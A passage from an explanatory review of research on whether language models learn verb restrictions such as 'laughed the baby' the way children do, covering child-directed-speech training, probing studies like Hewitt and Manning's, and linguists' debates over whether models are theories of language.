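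Misra and Kim present this as a prediction about children, and they have designed experiments to test it. They are right to be cautious, because they only used models that had already learned that "donate" resists a pattern that "deliver" allows, and that reproduced the results of earlier experiments with children. The models' resemblance to children is therefore partly a result of how they were chosen. The study does show that a model can acquire these abilities from speech to children alone.

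### Does speech to children make verbs easier to learn?

Caregivers use short, repetitive sentences, which might explain why children need so few of them. One early study, using a simple model of which words occur near each other, found that speech to children separated causative verbs from other verbs better than speech or writing for adults did. But Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, point out that the study covered only 32 verbs. It also tested only whether the two groups of verbs occur near different words, not whether a model avoids errors like "laughed the baby".

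Padovani and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on equal amounts of speech to children, adult conversation, books and other published writing, and Wikipedia. They tested the models' grasp of verb meaning with sentence pairs such as "You can sit out here by me" and "You can try out here by me". Scrambling the word order in the training text made learning harder from every source, but less so from both kinds of speech than from writing. So the advantage may come from spoken language in general rather than from the way people talk to children.

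The choice of test also matters. In *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs* (2026), Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained small models on 10 million words each and had them complete sentence openings taken from children's speech, such as "I like to play with my". The model trained on speech to children produced an acceptable sentence 92.8% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the one trained on educational web pages. On BLiMP, the web-page model did better, scoring 68.0% to the other's 63.7%. Short sentences are easier to get right, but that can't fully explain the difference in completions, because a model trained only on short sentences from the web produced acceptable ones 59.9% of the time. Another language model judged the completions, though it agreed well with experts on a sample.

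None of these studies checks whether a small model goes through a period of producing errors like "Mom laughed the baby" and then stops.

### Why might children need less?

One explanation is that children have built-in biases that rule out many wrong hypotheses. Researchers use "impossible" languages to test whether models share these biases. These are artificial languages with rules that no human language has, such as forming a question by reversing all the words of a statement. If a model learned them as easily as English, it would lack something that guides people. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kallini and others in which impossible languages were harder for models to learn. Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell reply that models learn many impossible languages just as well as real ones, and that the ones they learn less well are more complex or random. This is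 a serious objection to treating the models as humanlike learners. But even if Bowers and Mitchell are right, the bias children need for "laugh" could be about how people think of causes rather than about grammar.

Another explanation is that children talk with people who react to them. A caregiver who asks "What?" after "Mom laughed the baby" shows the child that something went wrong, even without correcting the grammar. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues cite three experiments in which people needed feedback to learn complex structures such as the dative alternation. They also compared the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, a later model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. On sentences like "The dog who ate the cakes is/are", the original model's pattern of errors did not correlate with people's (−0.04), and they report that the later model's errors were more humanlike.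 However, OpenAI had also trained the later model to follow instructions, so feedback may not be the cause.

Feedback wasn't necessary for the causative result, since text-davinci-002 reached 0.92 without being trained on it. Feedback might still reduce the amount of text a learner needs, but BabyLM offers little support for that so far. In 2025, the organizers let models learn from a larger "teacher" model, and the results were generally worse than with plain text in the Strict track. The best of these entries scored 37.6 overall, below GPT-BERT. However, a teacher model that grades stories is a poor substitute for a parent, so these results are better evidence about current methods than about how children learn.

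Caroline Rowland, who worked with Ambridge on the 2011 study of invented verbs, puts more weight on how children explore. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, the framework that she and her colleagues published in 2025 describes children combining sight, hearing and touch and creating situations to learn from, for example by pointing at things or crawling toward them. Adding pictures to small models hasn't produced a comparable benefit. The only multimodal entry in the 2025 competition scored 19.9 overall, below the organizers' multimodal baselines and well below the text-only models. But a picture with a caption leaves out most of what Rowland describes, and is a particularly poor source for learning causatives. A child who sees someone hit a truck with a hammer can tell that the person broke it directly, while a model has to infer this from how people write about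 trucks and hammers.

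## Does predicting human judgments show that a model understands language?

A program trained only on text can predict which sentences about trucks and hammers people will accept, even though it has never seen either. Whether it understands those sentences depends on what "understand" means. The weakest claim is that the model predicts people's judgments, which the 0.92 correlation establishes for 60 familiar verbs. A stronger claim is that it represents the sentence structure and word meanings that lead people to those judgments. There is now good evidence that models represent a lot of sentence structure, but the evidence on meaning is weaker. The strongest claim is that the model explains human language, and the case for that is weaker still.

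### Is there grammar inside the models?

Much of the recent argument has taken place in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026) with commentaries from other researchers. Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position, arguing that the models don't replace theories of grammar but do show that a system can learn much of grammar from statistics.

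Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) make one of the harshest criticisms in *Large language models are not about natural language*. They call the models "useless for linguistics" because the models are probabilistic and analyze strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures, in which words form groups within larger groups. In "The key to the cabinets is missing", for example, "is" agrees with "key" rather than the closer noun "cabinets", because "to the cabinets" is only part of a larger phrase about the key.

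In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to the commentators, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) call this argument the "String Statistics Strawman". It assumes that a system trained on strings can only represent strings. But people learn language from sound, and nobody concludes that they can only represent sounds. Linguists also have grammars that are both probabilistic and hierarchical. So the argument fails as a claim about what models could learn in principle, but this doesn't show what they have learned.

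Behavioral tests give part of the answer. In results that Futrell and Mahowald present, GPT-2 always gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one after a plural subject ("keys"), and did so 79% of the time after a singular one ("key"). People's accuracy on this task is 85%. But a model can do well on such tests by using a shortcut. Ahuja and colleagues therefore trained models on text in which the subject always stood right next to its verb. That text fits the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it equally well. When tested on sentences where the two rules conflict, the models made the verb agree with the subject.

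Other researchers look at a model's internal numbers directly. In a 2019 experiment that Müller cites, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning studied BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words. The larger version of BERT represents each word in a sentence as a list of 1,024 numbers. Linguists, for their part, can draw the sentence as a tree in which each word is linked to the word it depends on, and count the links between any two words. Hewitt and Manning looked for a single matrix *B* that would make the quantity

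$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

as close as possible to the number of links between words *i* and *j*, where *h* is a word's list of numbers. They fitted *B* to newspaper sentences with known trees and then used it to reconstruct the trees of new sentences. It recovered 82.5% of the links. Simply linking each word to its neighbor recovers 48.9%, and the same method applied to a network that combined words through random connections recovered 59.8%.

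This experiment gives evidence about BERT's internal numbers, which behavioral tests can't supply. BERT's training included no syntax trees, but its internal numbers contain most of the information in them, in a form simple enough for one matrix to extract. The experiment doesn't show that BERT uses this information when it predicts a word. Futrell and Mahowald also warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find structure that isn't there, which is why the comparison with random connections matters.

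To find out what information a model uses, researchers change its internal numbers and see how its predictions change. For example, they might copy some of the numbers from a sentence about one key into a sentence about several keys, and check whether "is" becomes more probable. In 2025, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald used such interventions and found that models process English questions, relative clauses and other constructions with a displaced phrase partly through shared internal structure.

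These experiments tested sentence structure, not causative verbs. A direct test for causatives would find the numbers in the model that distinguish "laugh" from "roll", swap them, and see whether the model then preferred "Someone laughed the man". If the same swap also worked for "cry" and "giggle", that would be strong evidence that the model treats these verbs as a class and hasn't just learned each one separately.

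### Learning words from other words

Critics doubt that a model can know what "laugh" means if it has never heard anyone laugh. Ambridge and Blything answer with a question from their former colleague Franklin Chang: how did you learn the meaning of "abdicate"? No British monarch has abdicated in their lifetimes, so they must have learned the word from the sentences it appears in. They argue that blind children learn the verb "see" the same way, a case that Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman made famous in 1985. No one can point to what "seem", "need" or "none" refers to, either. Ambridge and Blything conclude that people learn all words except concrete nouns and action verbs from their linguistic context.

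That exception is a problem for them, because "roll", "break", "cut" and "fall" are action verbs. Children watch balls roll and cups break while adults talk about it. So the argument from "abdicate" doesn't apply to many of the verbs that Ambridge and Blything tested.

Even "abdicate" depends on other words. Someone who learns that it means giving up a throne already knows what giving something up is, partly from having done it. The blind child in Landau and Gleitman's study also connected her words to experience. When told to look up, she reached up with her hands and kept her head still. Language had helped her work out that "look" involves exploring things, and she explored by touch. These cases show that people can learn many new words through language once they have connected others to the world, but not that anyone could learn a whole vocabulary through language alone.

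To extend the point to the whole vocabulary, Müller cites the linguist Wolfgang Klein, who argued in 1986 that nobody could learn Chinese by sitting in a room while loudspeakers played it. Müller finds it odd that researchers who study constructions now praise models that learn this way, since they used to insist on grounding, the connection of words to perception and action. He cites a 2011 textbook that Ambridge co-wrote as one example of that older view. Klein's example is a good reason to think that children don't learn the way GPT-3 did. But it is about what people can do, so it doesn't show that a program trained on billions of words learns nothing about meaning.

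Müller also borrows an example from research on how people picture what they read. Readers of "He hammered the nail into the wall" infer that the nail is horizontal, but if the sentence says "floor" instead, they infer that it is vertical. Müller says that a model trained only on language can't learn this unless its training text makes it explicit. This claim seems too strong, because text that describes walls as upright and nails as going straight in contains enough information to work out the answer.

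Ambridge and Blything make this point more generally. They asked a model for a Shakespearean sonnet summarizing the plot of the television series *Ted Lasso*, and they agree with researchers who think that predicting text that well requires something like a representation of the real world. In their example, a model's internal activity for "cat" overlaps with its activity for "kitten" much as its activity for "dog" overlaps with that for "puppy". Similarly, French "rire" resembles English "laugh" because each often appears with its language's word for "make".

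The illustration supports only a weaker claim, that the model has captured relations between words, which could come entirely from how people use them in text. But people write differently about laughing and cutting because the events differ, so a model that learns the pattern also learns something about the events. This may be enough to predict that "laugh" goes with "make".

Ambridge and Blything concede that human learning needs a "non-trivial amount" of grounding and that input from sight and touch would presumably improve the models. They add that no traditional theory derives numerical predictions about verbs from what people see and touch either. This is a fair defense of their model against rival theories, but those theories' failure to explain meaning is not evidence that GPT-3 understands it.

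A model trained on text can understand "roll" to a considerable degree, if understanding means using the word in the right sentences and drawing the right conclusions from them. But GPT-3 took only text, so it didn't understand "roll" at all if understanding requires recognizing a rolling ball. Many newer models also take images, so researchers can test them on both abilities.

### Is the model a theory?

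Ambridge and Blything say that "the model is the theory". On their definition, a good theory uses its own concepts, such as force in physics, to account for the known facts and make testable predictions about new cases. Critics object that nobody knows what a language model is doing. Ambridge and Blything attribute this objection to Kodner, Payne and Heinz's *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, among others. They reply that engineers have written down every detail of how the model works in thousands of lines of code, and that this code is a theory of how speakers learn verbs. They think the critics want an intuitive description, which something as complex as language may not have.

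Müller objects that this confuses the code with the trained network. Programmers understand the code, which adjusts the network's numbers during training. The trained network's behavior depends on those numbers, but nobody chose them and nobody can tell what they do just by reading them. If the same code were used to train a network only on Japanese, that network would learn nothing about "laugh", so whatever GPT-3 learned about that verb isn't in the code.

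He then imagines a perfect replica of a human brain. It could do everything the 48 Liverpool students did, and it would be a masterpiece of engineering. But it wouldn't explain why "Someone laughed the man" sounds wrong, any more than the students' own brains do.

The replica is a good argument against treating the trained network as a theory of what speakers know, but a weaker one against treating it as a theory of how they learn. An anonymous reviewer had already pointed out to Ambridge and Blything that speakers give reliable judgments too, and nobody calls speakers theories. Ambridge and Blything answered that engineers chose the model's design and learning procedure, and that other choices would have produced better or worse predictions. This answer is reasonable because it treats the model as a testable claim about learning, namely that a network of a certain design, trained to predict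 the next word of certain text, will come to prefer "made the man laugh".

However, OpenAI hasn't published the code for text-davinci-002. Ambridge and Blything say in a footnote that this doesn't matter, because the code exists even if no one can see it. But researchers can't check or improve a theory they can't read. They could check and improve a fully open model, but they would still want to know why "laugh" and "roll" differ. The old theory about direct causation explains the difference in a sentence and predicts the ratings nearly as well as text-davinci-002 does.

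### Grammatical or just probable?

Danny Fox and Roni Katzir replied to Ambridge and Blything in the same issue of *Theoretical Linguistics*. They object that the best theories of human language distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker says or accepts on an occasion. These theories also distinguish what is correct from what is likely. Fox and Katzir argue that language models make neither distinction. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, gives an example of each combination of correct and probable:

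| Sentence | Correct? | Probable? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim danced | Yes | Yes |
| The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded | Yes | No |
| The key to the cabinets were missing | No | Yes |
| The a dog saw | No | No |

People say things like "The key to the cabinets were missing", but they can usually see the mistake when someone points it out. "The mouse the cat the dog the bee stung bit chased ran" follows the rules of English (the bee stung the dog, the dog bit the cat, the cat chased the mouse, and the mouse ran), but hardly anyone can follow it. The usual explanation is that the listener's memory fails while the grammar is fine. Katzir sees no evidence that models have this kind of difficulty, and he thinks that when models make mistakes, they have no underlying knowledge of the correct grammar.

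Probability alone is a poor guide to grammar. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2<sup>−49</sup> and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2<sup>−55</sup>. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. They point out that human ratings also depend on word frequency, length and plausibility, not only grammar. Comparing nearly identical sentences removes much of the effect of these other factors, for both models and people.

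This reply shows how researchers can look for grammatical knowledge in a system that outputs only probabilities. It doesn't show that the model itself treats a rare sentence differently from an incorrect one, which is what Katzir asks for.

Müller agrees that competence and performance are different, but he rejects Fox and Katzir's claim that a model without the distinction is not a scientific theory. Usage-based construction grammarians also reject the distinction, and they clearly have theories. A theory could be wrong because it lacks the distinction, but it would still be a theory. Müller himself thinks that a language model contains no theory of language, right or wrong.

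Callegari and Simonsen (2026), in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, argue that researchers shouldn't use tests of human competence to judge a model's competence. They note that birds and airplanes both fly, but by very different means. This is a sensible warning about a single score like 0.92, but linguists also have to infer human competence from behavior. If a model keeps following a rule in sentences designed to rule out shortcuts, and changing its internal numbers changes its answers in the expected way, that is evidence of some kind of grammatical knowledge, even if that knowledge differs from a person's.

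### Models as stand-ins and tools

A model can help linguists without being a theory. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, consider using models as stand-ins for theories that also assume little built-in grammar but differ from the models in other important ways. Suppose a psychologist thinks that children learn verb restrictions through general-purpose learning, but has no working program that does this. If a language model learned the restrictions from as much speech as a child hears, this would support the psychologist's view, even if the model were unlike a child in most other ways. Katzir, a co-author of the paper, calls this use "potentially interesting", but he asks which theory the models are supposed to stand in for, and he thinks they haven't yet challenged linguistic theory.

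Ambridge now makes a similar but more modest argument himself. In a 2026 commentary on the article by Futrell and Mahowald, he calls language models an "existence proof" that a learner can acquire a productive grammar from individual utterances, without starting from abstract rules or categories. He writes that he would uninvent the models if he could. He also admits that they lack grounded meanings and need implausible amounts of input, but says this doesn't matter for an existence proof. He is right that these limitations don't matter to whether any learner could do it, but they do matter to whether a child could.

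Ambridge adds that the models don't build abstract rules and categories either, except in a "distributed, emergent sense". That exception could be large. If the trees that Hewitt and Manning recovered from BERT count as grammatical structure, the models show that a learner can develop such structure from text, but not that it can use language without it.

In another commentary, *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) objects to treating language models as "model systems" for human language, in the way that mice are for some human diseases. He uses three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: what problem a system solves, what steps and representations it uses, and what physical machinery carries them out. The machinery of a language model is plainly unlike a brain. The steps can differ too, even when the problem is the same. Two programs can compute the same series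 of numbers by different methods, and sharks and dolphins find prey by different senses. So even if a model solves the same problem as a person, someone still has to work out how a brain could solve it in real time. Resnik imagines aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists, and he asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. He does accept language models as tools, for instance to estimate how predictable a word is in a theory of reading.

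Futrell and Mahowald expect more similarity, because a hard problem with many constraints may have only a few good solutions. Their main precedent is vision, where networks trained to recognize objects developed layers that resemble stages of the primate visual system. Resnik answers that language is several separate problems, but Futrell and Mahowald think people handle sound, grammar and meaning together. They would also want to study the aliens, just as dolphin scientists would learn a lot from a shark.

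That is a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't show that they work like people. A person and GPT-3 could give "Someone laughed the man" the same low score for different reasons. The person might reject it after picturing the event, while GPT-3 might rate it low because "laugh" so often appears with "make".
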